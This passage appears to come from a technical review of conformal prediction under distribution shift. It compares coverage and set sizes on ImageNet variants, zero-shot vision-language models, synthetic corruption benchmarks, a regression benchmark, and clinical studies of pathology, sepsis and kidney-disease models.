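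The size of the improvement is uncertain because the description of the experiment is ambiguous. Fillioux and colleagues write that they adapted and calibrated each model on ImageNet, but also that they tested it on the ImageNet version "used for adaptation". If the added layer learned from images of the variant, the model was already partly fitted to it, and the results would understate the loss of coverage. On V2, the mildest of the shifts, APS fell short of its target coverage with all three models, and CLIP's coverage was 86%. This is an exception to their conclusion that APS keeps its marginal coverage in challenging settings.

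The setup is clearer in a 2026 audit of models that need no added layer. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP and two models of the same type, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Sharma and Dutta fixed the thresholds on ordinary ImageNet images at a nominal 90%, and APS gave these coverages:

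| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R (200 labels) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A (200 labels) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The 86% coverage on Sketch is 22 points above Yilmaz and Heckel's result for APS. Their version of APS counts a random fraction of each class's own probability and Sharma and Dutta's does not, but most of the difference probably comes from the models. The choice of score also affects coverage. THR covered 77% to 84% of the sketches but only 29% to 45% of ImageNet-A. Averaged over the three models and four collections, RAPS covered 82% with 4.3 labels per set, and APS covered 84% with 9.6.

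CLIP maintained its coverage best on ImageNet-A, but it produced the largest sets. On ordinary ImageNet images, it needed 11.5 labels for 90% coverage with APS, compared with 5.5 for OpenCLIP and 5.0 for SigLIP. CLIP's sets are larger because it leaves more probability on the other classes. Its lower accuracy does not explain the difference, which remains on images that each model classifies correctly.

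SigLIP scores each class independently, and the scores do not add up to one, so the running total in APS is not meaningful. With the raw scores, APS returned 940 of the 1,000 labels on Sketch. After Sharma and Dutta converted the scores to probabilities that sum to one, it returned about nine.

### The list of labels

With a zero-shot model, the user can add a class by typing its name, and this alone can lower coverage. Sharma and Dutta calibrated the models with 250 class names and then added the other 750, while every test image still belonged to one of the original 250. THR coverage fell from 90% to between 78% and 80%, and APS coverage fell by at most 4 points.

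The probabilities have to sum to one, so every added name slightly lowers the true class's probability, which can then fall below THR's fixed cut-off. APS instead uses the total probability of the true class and the classes ranked above it. This total hardly changes if most of the new names rank below the true class.

The same effect complicates comparisons between studies of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Sharma and Dutta restricted both calibration and testing to the 200 classes in each collection. Yilmaz and Heckel kept all 1,000 labels for ImageNet-R to test how the imbalance affected their method. Kasa and Taylor do not specify which labels their predictors could return. A difference of a few points between these studies is therefore not evidence of a difference between models. The two collections also share only 86 classes, so they test different sets of objects.

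### Classes hidden in the average

The audit's main finding is that each of the three models had at least one class whose sketches were never covered, even though all three had a marginal coverage of about 86% on Sketch.

Sharma and Dutta used a simulation to test how low a class's coverage could fall by chance. They simulated a predictor with a true coverage of 90% in every class, gave each class 50 images, and recorded the lowest coverage of any class. Over 10,000 runs, this fell below 70% only 2.5% of the time. In the real data, 10% to 12% of all classes had coverage below 70%, which sampling noise cannot explain.

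They also report that 41% to 44% of classes had coverage below 90%, but with 50 images per class, about 38% would fall below 90% by chance alone. The shortfall is concentrated in a minority of classes with very low coverage. The bottom 5% of classes had coverage of at most 52% to 57%.

Some of this unevenness existed before the shift. On ordinary ImageNet images, APS had 90% marginal coverage but only about 20% coverage on the worst class. CLIP showed the same pattern on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, with calibration and test images from the same source. Marginal coverage was 90%, but coverage on the worst car model was 18%. With the shift to sketches, more classes fell short, and by larger amounts. Across the shifts, the average shortfall per class grew between two and ten times. The problem was milder on ImageNet-R, where 1% to 7% of classes had lower coverage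 than chance would explain.

Marginal coverage stays high because the sets nearly always contain the true class when the model's first choice is right. On Sketch, the sets contained the true class 97% to 99% of the time when the first choice was right and 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Most images from a class that the model usually gets wrong therefore fall in the group with lower coverage. In the classes whose coverage collapsed, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth, while in well-covered classes it ranked first.

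A user cannot reliably identify these classes from any single source measure that Sharma and Dutta tried. Across classes, coverage on Sketch had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on Sketch, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but only 0.06 to 0.19 with the source measures, which included accuracy, confidence and coverage on ordinary images. More complicated combinations of source measures might do better, but Sharma and Dutta did not test any.

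Raising the nominal rate increases coverage but makes the prediction sets very large. At a nominal 99.9%, coverage for CLIP's worst class on Sketch reached 31%, and the sets averaged 453 labels. Sharma and Dutta also tried corrections that use no target labels, but these left the worst class at or near zero coverage. Larger models did not help either. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of the sketches correctly, up from 66% for the smallest, but 11% of its classes still had coverage below 70%.

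Sharma and Dutta wrongly cite Kasa and Taylor as having found the same pattern in other networks, that marginal coverage holds but class coverage fails. Kasa and Taylor found marginal coverage well below target on these variants, and their evidence on individual classes comes from image datasets of plants and animals without a comparable shift.

### Set size as an alarm

Set size can be measured without labels, so if sets reliably grew when coverage fell, their size would be a convenient warning. Kasa and Taylor's results only partly support their claim that sets grow under shift, which they treat as a sign of the model's greater uncertainty. On ImageNet-R, the sets were smaller than on ordinary ImageNet in 6 of the 18 combinations of network and score.

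ViT-B with THR shows most clearly that coverage can fall without an increase in average set size. Its sets averaged 1.19 labels on ImageNet and 1.20 on ImageNet-A, while coverage fell from 90% to 49%. On ImageNet-R, coverage was 58% and the sets averaged 0.95 labels, so at least 5% of images got an empty set. Someone monitoring only average size might have mistaken these smaller sets for an improvement.

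The same thing seems to happen with ResNet-50 and RAPS on ImageNet-R, where coverage was 49% and the average set shrank from 3.78 to 3.49 labels. This example is less certain because Kasa and Taylor's RAPS figures for ResNet-50 are not all consistent. Its average coverage on images with added noise is 49% in one table, but the results by noise level in another table average 64%.

Set size does not work as a warning because it depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, not on whether they favour the right class. A confident mistake produces a short set, just as a confident correct answer does. With THR, even an uncertain model can produce shorter sets, because fewer classes reach the cut-off. RAPS sets can grow, but the penalty limits them. With a penalty of 0.1 for each rank below second and a threshold of 1, no class ranked twelfth or lower can enter the set, whatever the image.

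APS sets grow more under shift, but this growth is a poor measure of the coverage gap. ViT-B's APS sets were larger on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-A (27 labels versus 16), although coverage was higher on ImageNet-R. When Kasa and Taylor tested another transformer on images with artificially reduced contrast, its APS sets grew from 12 to 216 labels and coverage rose to 98%. An alarm based on set size would have gone off even though the sets missed fewer true labels than planned. In their 2024 follow-up, Kasa and colleagues conclude that uncorrected set sizes stay much the same whatever the coverage, which they call undesirable.

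Set size is more useful for comparing images within one collection. On Sketch, Sharma and Dutta found that APS sets with a single label contained the true class about 90% of the time, while sets with more than 100 labels did so 59% to 85% of the time. If a user accepted only sets of up to five labels, coverage on the accepted images would be 88% to 90%, and a person would have to classify the remaining quarter to half of the images. Sorting images by the model's confidence in its first choice worked equally well. Neither method guarantees coverage on the accepted images, because choosing images by the model's output changes the population. Coverage could be lower on a collection where the model makes more confident mistakes.

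### Accuracy as a guide to coverage

Many published tests report how much accuracy a network loses on a new dataset, but far fewer report coverage. For THR, the loss of accuracy is a fairly good guide to the loss of coverage. In Kasa and Taylor's results for six networks on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the two losses were within about 5 percentage points of each other in 17 of 18 cases. ViT-B, for example, lost 28 points of accuracy and 32 points of coverage on ImageNet-R. The exception was ResNet-50, which lost 76 points of accuracy and 87 points of coverage on ImageNet-A.

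This makes sense for sets of only one or two labels, which contain little beyond the model's first choice. When a shift makes the model misclassify an image, such a set usually misses the correct label too. The rule does not hold for larger sets. With APS on ImageNet-A, ViT-B lost 42 points of accuracy but only 10 points of coverage. The rule is also based on one study of networks trained on ImageNet. Among the zero-shot models, CLIP lost 19 points of accuracy between ordinary images and sketches, but no model's THR coverage fell by more than about 13 points.

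Accuracy on the target predicts coverage less well than the loss of accuracy from source to target. ResNet-50 classified 63% of V2 correctly and ViT-B 74%, yet both covered about 81% with THR. Both thresholds were calibrated for 90% coverage on the source, which ViT-B reaches with 1.19 labels per image and ResNet-50 with 2.05. The more accurate network therefore gives smaller sets but has no extra margin when the data change.

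Sharma and Dutta found the same pattern on Sketch with six zero-shot models trained on different collections of web images. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 66%, but APS coverage only from 84% to 87%. The model with the lowest coverage classified 61% of the sketches correctly, while CLIP, the least accurate, had 86% coverage. On ImageNet-A, however, larger versions of SigLIP raised both accuracy, from 44% to 80%, and coverage, from 74% to 88%, which was still below the target.

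Sharma and Dutta found that the rise in the median true-class score since calibration perfectly ranked the coverages of nine models on ImageNet-A. This is unsurprising because coverage depends only on the true-class scores. Calculating the rise also requires the true labels of the target images, and anyone who has those labels can measure coverage directly.

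## Choosing test shifts: computer-made changes or data from elsewhere

Gathering new photographs for a test takes time, and each collection shows how a predictor performs under only one change. Altering test images that already have labels takes less work. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. These shifts are synthetic, so someone who plans to use a predictor at another site needs to know how well the results carry over to natural shifts.

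### Coverage by severity

Kasa and Taylor applied their ImageNet thresholds to four of the corruptions. The table shows coverage with THR at a nominal 90%.

| Network and corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, lower contrast | 80.8% | 75.3% | 62.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 87.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50, noise | 77.9% | 68.7% | 52.4% | 31.4% | 11.5% |
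| ResNet-50, motion blur | 80.9% | 71.4% | 53.3% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B, lower contrast | 85.3% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 63.7% | 28.0% |
| ViT-B, brightness | 87.7% | 87.2% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 82.2% |
| ViT-B, noise | 84.8% | 82.1% | 77.1% | 68.3% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B, motion blur | 85.2% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 63.2% | 54.2% |

(Kasa and Taylor head the noise results "Gaussian blur", but for THR they match the averages that the same study gives for Gaussian noise.)

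Every figure is below 90%, even at severity 1. The levels are not comparable between corruptions, since at severity 5 ResNet-50 covers 76% of the brightened images and 7% of the low-contrast ones. An average over the five levels is also hard to interpret. ResNet-50's average for contrast is 51%, but its coverage is not within 10 points of that at any level.

Testing at only one mild level can also mislead. With RAPS, the prediction sets from DeiT-B, another of the transformers, contained the correct label for 93% of images at the lowest level of contrast loss, 92% at the third and 80% at the fifth. A tester who stopped at the third level would have reported slight overcoverage.

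In their version of the test, Correia and Louizos averaged over all 15 types of corruption and found THR coverage of 79% at severity 1, 59% at severity 3 and 30% at severity 5. The average set held about three labels at each severity. When they instead set the threshold with labelled corrupted images, an ideal recalibration, coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew to 11, 80 and 339 labels, the last about a third of ImageNet's classes.

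### What the experimenter controls

Testing on images corrupted at several severity levels shows how coverage changes with severity, while a natural test set gives only one measurement. The objects, labels and mix of classes stay the same at every level, so any fall in coverage comes from the corruption. Reusing the same images also removes most of the sampling noise from comparisons between levels. In ImageNet-R, both the style and the mix of classes change, so a fall in coverage can't be attributed to either one alone.

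Testing a computer-made change at more severity levels takes very little extra work. Siahkali and colleagues wanted five severities of noise on MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted handwritten digits, but the published files have only one severity per corruption, so they ran the noise function themselves at five settings.

Researchers can vary the strength of a natural shift by mixing shifted cases into ordinary ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) does the equivalent in a simulation, where 10% of target cases have noisier labels than the source. Testing on a mixture reveals little more about marginal coverage than testing on the two datasets separately, because with a fixed threshold the mixture's coverage is a weighted average of theirs. Unlike a severity scale, mixing changes how many cases have shifted rather than how far each one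 has shifted.

The weakness of the severity scale is that no level corresponds to a given natural shift. Coverage on ImageNet-V2 is about the same as under motion blur or contrast loss at severity 1 for ResNet-50, but close to that under contrast loss at severity 3 for ViT-B. The gap between the two networks also depends on the shift. Averaged over the four corruptions and five levels, coverage is 75% for ViT-B and 59% for ResNet-50, a lead of 16 points. The lead is 8 points on ImageNet-R and disappears on ImageNet-V2, so choosing ViT-B for its ImageNet-C results would not improve coverage on newly collected ordinary photographs.

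### A regression benchmark with both kinds of shift

The fullest comparison of synthetic and real data is in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023). It assembles eight tasks in which a network estimates one number from a small image. Two of the tasks use computer-generated images. In one, the network counts cells in a simulated microscope picture, and in the other it estimates the angle of a rendered chair.

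Each of the two datasets has an unshifted version and two shifted ones. In the "tails" version, training and calibration images have only middle values (50 to 150 cells, or 15° to 75°), while the test images span the full range (1 to 200 cells, or 0° to 90°). In the "gap" version, the training and calibration images lack the middle values instead.

The other six tasks use real images:

- **Asset wealth:** a wealth index from satellite images, with different African countries in the test set.
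- **Heart volume:** the volume of the left ventricle from ultrasound. The source images show the heart at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and the test images show it just before one, when the volume is large.
- **Brain tumour:** the tumour's area in slices of MRI scans, with the scans divided at random.
- **Skin lesion:** the lesion's area in skin photographs, from Austria to Australia.
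- **Nuclei:** the area of cell nuclei in stained tissue, with the test tissue from another institution that preserves and stains it differently.
- **Buildings:** the built-up area in aerial images, from two American cities to a rural part of Austria.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods at a nominal coverage of 90%. Five return an interval for every image. The one they call conformal prediction returns fixed-width intervals based on the absolute residual. The other four are quantile regression, an ensemble of five networks, a network that predicts a mean and a variance (the Gaussian method), and an ensemble of those. The remaining five methods add a rule for abstaining on some images.

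All ten methods are conformal predictors in practice, because Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted every method's intervals on the validation images, as in conformalized quantile regression. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval, counted as negative if the value lies inside. The adjustment makes coverage on the validation images 90% for every method. Coverage on the unshifted test images should also be about 90%, because they are exchangeable with the validation images. The ten methods covered between 89.6% and 91.2% of the unshifted cell and chair images.

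The results in the table are averages over five trained networks. The last two columns are for the Gaussian method when it abstains on unfamiliar images, with coverage computed on the remaining images.

| Task | Conformal, fixed width | Gaussian | Gaussian, abstaining | Images answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Cells, tails | 55% | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Cells, gap | 64% | 66% | 89% | 49% |
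| Chairs, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Chairs, tails | 62% | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Chairs, gap | 66% | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| Asset wealth | 87% | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart volume | 60% | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain tumour | 89% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Skin lesion | 71% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Nuclei | 84% | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings | 64% | 70% | 77% | 65% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any real task, and they rarely came as close as the 89% measured on brain tumours. Results at nominal rates of 80% and 95% followed the same pattern.

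On the synthetic tasks, the experimenter's choice of range largely determines the coverage. Two-thirds of the full range of chair angles lies between 15° and 75°. If the intervals cover 90% of the images in that range and none outside it, total coverage is 60%, close to the measured 62%. For cells, half of the counts are in range, so the same calculation gives 45%. The measured 55% implies that about a fifth of the out-of-range images are covered, assuming that the counts are evenly spread. Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the test range in steps and found that coverage fell at each one, as this arithmetic predicts. A different range would have produced a different coverage gap, so the 62% does not estimate the coverage a user would get on other data.

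### Where coverage held up, and where it did not

The brain tumour task has almost no shift, because its scans were divided at random and are therefore exchangeable. Its coverage gap of 1.4 points could be chance. The 6,252 test slices come from only about 97 scans, and if misses within a scan had a correlation of just 0.1, calibration and test sampling together would give a standard error of about 1.5 points. All five methods without abstention fell slightly short of the target coverage, but they share the same scans, so their agreement is little extra evidence of a real gap.

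Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that the change of country within Africa in the asset wealth task is a milder shift than the change of continent in the buildings task. Their follow-up gives this limited support. They replaced the Austrian test area with Vienna or with a county in Washington State, expecting that one or both might be closer to the American source cities, but saw no clear trend in coverage. Distance on a map is evidently a poor measure of shift. The increase in the model's average error from validation to test images tracked the loss of coverage better on every task but one, though computing it requires target labels.

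The exception was the nuclei task, where fixed-width intervals covered 84% of the test images and the Gaussian method 59%. Gustafsson and colleagues note that methods with variable-width intervals struggle on this task, but they don't explain why. The ensemble of ordinary networks also varies its widths, yet it covered 81%. The large drops in coverage came with methods that train a network to predict the width or the limits directly, including quantile regression, which covered 68%.

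These networks probably estimated their own errors poorly on tissue with an unfamiliar stain. With fixed-width intervals, the share of errors beyond the cut-off rose only from 10% to 16%, so the predictions themselves had not become much worse. The Gaussian intervals were wider than the fixed ones on the validation images, averaging 1,212 pixels against 994, but still missed the true value far more often on the test images, so they must have been too narrow where the errors were large.

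Fixed widths had the lowest coverage of the five methods on heart volume, skin lesions and buildings, so they are not always safer. The ensemble of Gaussian networks covered 80%, 82% and 81% on those three datasets. A tester who had used only the cell and chair images would have seen much smaller differences between methods and missed the reversal on nuclei.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

The clearest difference between the synthetic and real tasks concerns abstention. The method in the table works as follows.

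1. The network turns every training image into 512 numbers, called features.
2. A mixture of four bell-shaped distributions, fitted to those features, gives the density at any point, which is high where training images are common.
3. The cut-off is set so that 5% of the validation images have a density too low to pass.
4. A new image gets an interval only if its density passes the cut-off.

On the tails version of the cell task, this raised the Gaussian method's coverage from 54% to 89% but left 46% of the images unanswered. On heart volume, the method abstained on 29% of the images, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Abstaining by the distance to the ten most similar training images showed the same contrast between the two tasks. Abstaining by the network's own predicted variance gave a partial gain on the tails version of the cell task but otherwise did little in either setting.

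Gustafsson and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are typical. They tried changing the numbers of mixture components and neighbours, using another distance measure, and adding a constraint on the features, but none of these helped noticeably. These are variations on simple methods, so a much better density model might still help.

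The construction of the test sets suggests a different reason. A "tails" test set mixes images like the calibration images with images unlike them. Once the unlike images are removed, the rest are nearly exchangeable with the calibration images, and 90% coverage follows from the theory. In the heart test set, every image shows the heart at a different moment from the source images, so a perfect detector would reject them all.

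The coverage of the rejected images fits this account. Based on the averages in the table, the Gaussian intervals would have covered roughly 14% of the rejected cell images but about 68% of the rejected heart images, which is close to the 75% for the heart images that were not rejected. Because the intervals were not much more likely to miss unfamiliar heart images, removing those images could not raise coverage much.

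The heart volume images are real, but the experimenters created the shift by choosing which moment went into which set. Abstention failed there too, so whether a shift is natural or artificial may matter less than whether part of the target still resembles the source. The benchmark does not test this directly, which would require restricting the range of labels in a real dataset while keeping everything else the same.

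### Do rankings and repairs carry over?

A synthetic test could still be useful for choosing between models if it ranked them correctly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared accuracy under 15 computer-made corruptions with accuracy on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They set the computer-made corruptions to severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

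Across models, the correlation between average accuracy on artificially altered images and on real ones was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow alone, although artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person. The correlation was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

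Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers need not photograph real bad weather is too strong for a coverage test. A correlation would be just as high if every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, but a user of prediction sets needs to know the level of coverage. Their study also measures accuracy rather than coverage, and the nuclei results show that coverage can collapse for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

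Yilmaz and Heckel tested whether threshold corrections learned on ImageNet-C transfer to natural variants of ImageNet. They took 90 corrupted versions of ImageNet, from 18 corruptions at five levels, and found the threshold that would give the desired coverage on each. They then trained a small network to predict that threshold from the classifier's confidence, which can be measured without labels. They tried five summaries of confidence, from a plain average to a histogram, and applied the trained predictors to the natural variants.

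Even the best of them, which used a histogram without its highest-confidence bin, failed to reduce the coverage gap consistently across nominal rates. Yilmaz and Heckel's own method, which needs no synthetic training sets, did better. One plausible reason for the failure is that corruption and natural change affect confidence differently. Blurring a photograph tends to lower a network's confidence, but the network may misclassify an unfamiliar breed of cat without losing confidence, so a rule learned from corrupted images would correct too little. Training a four-layer network on only 90 datasets from 18 corruptions may also have contributed.

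Correia and Louizos compared existing corrections on both kinds of shift, with mixed results. ImageNet-C at severity 1 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam are easy to compare because their uncorrected coverage was almost equal (78.7% and 79.6%).

| Correction | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 88.9% | 67.7% |
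| Optimal transport, first version | 92.7% | 85.2% |
| Optimal transport, second version | 94.8% | 88.2% |
| Scaling by entropy | 96.6% | 95.2% |

The three corrections with the highest coverage kept their order. The separate thresholds, from *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, closed most of the gap on ImageNet-C but more than doubled it on iWildCam. Correia and Louizos suspect either that the shifts the method assumes do not match the change of cameras, or that iWildCam's very uneven class sizes disrupt the fitting. The second explanation would be unrelated to the shift being natural.

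Likelihood-ratio weights, which make calibration cases count more if they resemble the target data, barely helped on iWildCam in this comparison. But *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* found that they brought average coverage close to the nominal 80% on its own selection of cameras. So these weights are not always ineffective under natural shifts.

Methods that guard against a worst case have an additional advantage in synthetic tests. They need a budget, the largest shift that the prediction sets should withstand. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* points out that when the experimenter creates the perturbation, its known size is a natural budget. With the budget set this way, the robust sets kept their coverage on altered ImageNet images, while standard sets lost more and more coverage. When the data come from elsewhere,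 such as a new hospital, the experimenter isn't given the size of the shift and has to choose the budget some other way.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is more realistic because it keeps one budget for all five severities of noise, motion blur and fog. The robust methods had higher coverage than standard conformal prediction, but all of them got worse as severity rose, and the fixed budget was eventually too small. A larger budget would have raised coverage but also made the prediction sets larger.

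### Matching the test to the claim

Synthetic shifts suit claims about a known physical cause. If a camera's exposure is likely to drift, a tester can measure the range of drift, reproduce it on labelled images and find where coverage becomes unacceptable. The fog and snow results are a reason to check a few real examples first. Restricting the label range is a good way to test extrapolation, provided the tester reports coverage inside and outside the range separately and does not present the average as a typical loss of coverage.

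Supporting a claim about coverage at another site requires labelled data from other sites, ideally several. Developers can tune and compare methods on corrupted images, where tests are easy to repeat, and keep the natural data for the final measurement. If a method passes the test on corrupted images but fails on natural data, as abstention did on the heart images, developers should use the natural result to decide whether to adopt it.

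## Checking coverage across hospitals, scanners and patient groups

When a predictor moves to another hospital, the equipment, the laboratory, the patients and sometimes the rules for assigning labels change together, so a low coverage figure doesn't show which change caused it. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of changing the scanner.

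### The same slides on two scanners

The system sorts prostate biopsies, which are small tissue samples taken with a needle, into benign and cancerous. It was trained and calibrated on 7,788 biopsies from men in a Stockholm screening trial. Each class had its own threshold, so a change in the share of cancers should not by itself lower coverage.

The researchers had images of 449 slides from two scanners. They trained and calibrated on images from one scanner, tested on images from both, and then swapped the scanners. The tissue, stain, patients and labels were identical, so only the scanner could cause a difference. Coverage matched the nominal rate on the scanner used for training and calibration, but not on the other. In the experiment they describe in most detail, the predictor missed more often than planned at every nominal rate.

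They also tested slides from two outside laboratories.

| Test slides | Number | What differs from the training data | Coverage | Cases needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm trial, other men | 794 | Only the men | Valid | – |
| Stockholm trial, other scanner | 449 | Scanner | Not valid | 49 |
| Karolinska University Hospital | 330 | Laboratory and scanner | Not valid | 10 |
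| Stavanger University Hospital | 1,220 | Laboratory, scanner and pathologists | Not valid | 12 |

The same pathologist labelled the first three sets, but Stavanger's own department labelled the Stavanger slides. Differences between pathologists' diagnoses could therefore explain part of the failure at Stavanger, but not the failure at Karolinska.

The last column comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of numbers. The test calculates the share of each sample at or below every possible cut-off, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If the numbers are true-answer scores from the calibration and test cases, the statistic is the largest difference between measured and nominal coverage at any nominal rate. Olsson and colleagues drew random samples of increasing size from each outside set to find how many cases the test needed to detect a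 difference at the 5% significance level. They do not state how often the test had to detect a difference at a given sample size for that size to count as enough.

Ten cases were enough only because the difference was very large. With 837 calibration cases, the usual formula gives a significant result from ten new cases only if the distance is at least about 0.43. An observed distance of 0.1 would need about 240 new cases to be significant, and a distance of 0.05 would need more than 6,000. A user worried about a gap of 5 points at one nominal rate would do better to measure coverage at that rate directly. The test also assumes independent cases. In the Stockholm test set, each man contributed six or seven biopsies on average, so the first ten slides to arrive at a new laboratory might come from only two men. A random sample from the whole collection is more varied.

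The study's headline result is one miss in 794 home biopsies at a nominal 99.9%, but its calibration set was too small for the standard conformal guarantee to support that level with single-label prediction sets. It held 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. Under the standard rank formula, a 99.9% threshold needs at least 999 cases in each class, and with fewer, every prediction set must contain both labels. Many of the study's sets contained only one label, so the study cannot have used that formula. The strictest useful threshold that these samples support has an expected coverage of about 99.7%.

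The study's last test used 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that pathologists also find difficult. The prediction sets left out the correct label for three of them (1.7%) and contained both labels for 80%. Olsson and colleagues present this as a success because the system made 44 errors without conformal prediction. Three is a large improvement, but even at 99.7% coverage one would expect only about 0.5 misses on average in 179 biopsies.

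### Two sepsis models, from one hospital to many

Coverage held up much better in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted whether patients with sepsis would die in hospital, using 103 measurements from their first day in intensive care. The source data came from MIMIC-IV, a database from one hospital in Boston, and the target data came from eICU, which covers 208 hospitals across the United States. The predictor used separate thresholds for death and survival.

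Prediction sets with 90% nominal coverage missed the true outcome for 10.5% of the 4,187 test patients in Boston and 11.8% of the 10,362 in eICU. Among patients who died, the miss rate was 11.1% in Boston and 12.7% in eICU. Among survivors, it was 10.3% in Boston and 11.6% in eICU. The two databases differed significantly on 93 of the 103 measurements.

Larger prediction sets compensated for a weaker model. The share of sets containing both outcomes, which are always correct, rose from 29% to 39%. A clinician who acts only on sets with a single outcome would see a larger change than the change in coverage, because the share of those sets that were wrong rose from 15% to 19%. Among eICU patients whose set contained only death, 54% survived. This can happen even with nearly 90% coverage because survivors outnumber deaths about five to one, so misclassifying a small share of survivors produces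 many errors relative to the number of deaths.

The two databases define sepsis differently. The Boston patients met a formal standard of suspected infection plus organ failure, while the eICU patients had sepsis as their recorded diagnosis on admission. This difference affects which patients were included, but the outcome in both databases was death in hospital, and mortality was almost equal (16.5% and 17.0%). Neither the case mix nor the outcome definition therefore made coverage much harder to maintain.

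Coverage was worse for a related model. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used the same two databases to predict which of three courses a patient would follow: rapid death, recovery, or continued need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The table shows coverage for both models at the nominal rates each study reports.

| Nominal coverage | Death or survival, Boston | Death or survival, eICU | Three courses, Boston | Three courses, eICU |
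|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 94.8% | – | – |
| 90% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 85% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 86.1% | 82.1% |
| 80% | – | – | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| 75% | – | – | 76.7% | 65.0% |

The three-course model has almost no coverage gap at 90% but a 10-point gap at 75%, so a test at 90% alone would have missed the problem. At 90%, 74% of the eICU sets contained two or three of the three courses, up from 51% in Boston, which made them more likely to include the true course. At 75%, only 16% of the eICU sets contained more than one course. The overall coverage at 90% is also an average over uneven groups, with 97% for rapid deaths, 94% for continued illness and 86% for recoveries.

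Differences in definitions may have hurt the results more here, because the three courses depend on the time from which they are measured. The starting point in Boston was when the records first met the criteria for sepsis, and in eICU it was admission to intensive care. Rapid deaths were about twice as common in eICU (8.2% against 4.0%). The study cannot separate the effect of the different starting points from that of the change of hospitals.

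At very high nominal rates, coverage fell short even in Boston, where the model was developed. At 99.9%, the model for death and survival missed 1.1% of Boston patients and 0.9% of eICU patients, about ten times the planned rate in both groups, so the move to new hospitals doesn't explain the shortfall. A possible cause is that Yang and colleagues also used the calibration patients to tune the model, which tends to make those patients' scores too low.

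### A collapse in kidney disease

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the largest loss of coverage in this group of studies. Eniolade trained five chronic kidney disease (CKD) models on data from a hospital in Vellore, India, calibrated them on 60 patients and tested them on 61 others. With a target coverage of 90%, measured coverage was between 80% and 98% on those 61 patients, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a small demonstration version of MIMIC-IV.

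The prediction sets showed little sign of a problem. Four of the models returned exactly one label for 80% to 100% of the American patients, and the fifth did so for 47%. All the remaining sets were empty.

The difference in case mix cannot by itself explain the loss of coverage. Kidney disease was present in 62.5% of the Indian patients and only 23.7% of the American ones, which Eniolade calls the most direct cause of the models' poor probabilities on the new patients. But one of the models, a random forest, gave prediction sets that missed the true diagnosis for only two of the 61 Indian patients it was tested on. Of those 61, 23 did not have the disease. In the worst case for a change of mix, both misses were among these 23, so coverage was 91% for patients without the disease and 100% for those with it. Applying the American mix to those rates gives 93% coverage, but the measured figure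 was 21%. Logistic regression missed 12 of the Indian patients, so the same worst case gives 60%, compared with a measured 24%.

The models themselves failed on the American patients, ranking people with and without kidney disease about as well as chance, although they had separated the two groups perfectly among the Indian patients. Seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the American data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. Logistic regression gave each American patient a single label and covered 23.7% of them, exactly the share with the disease. A model that diagnosed everyone with the disease would produce this result, and the average error of 76 points in its probabilities is consistent with that explanation.

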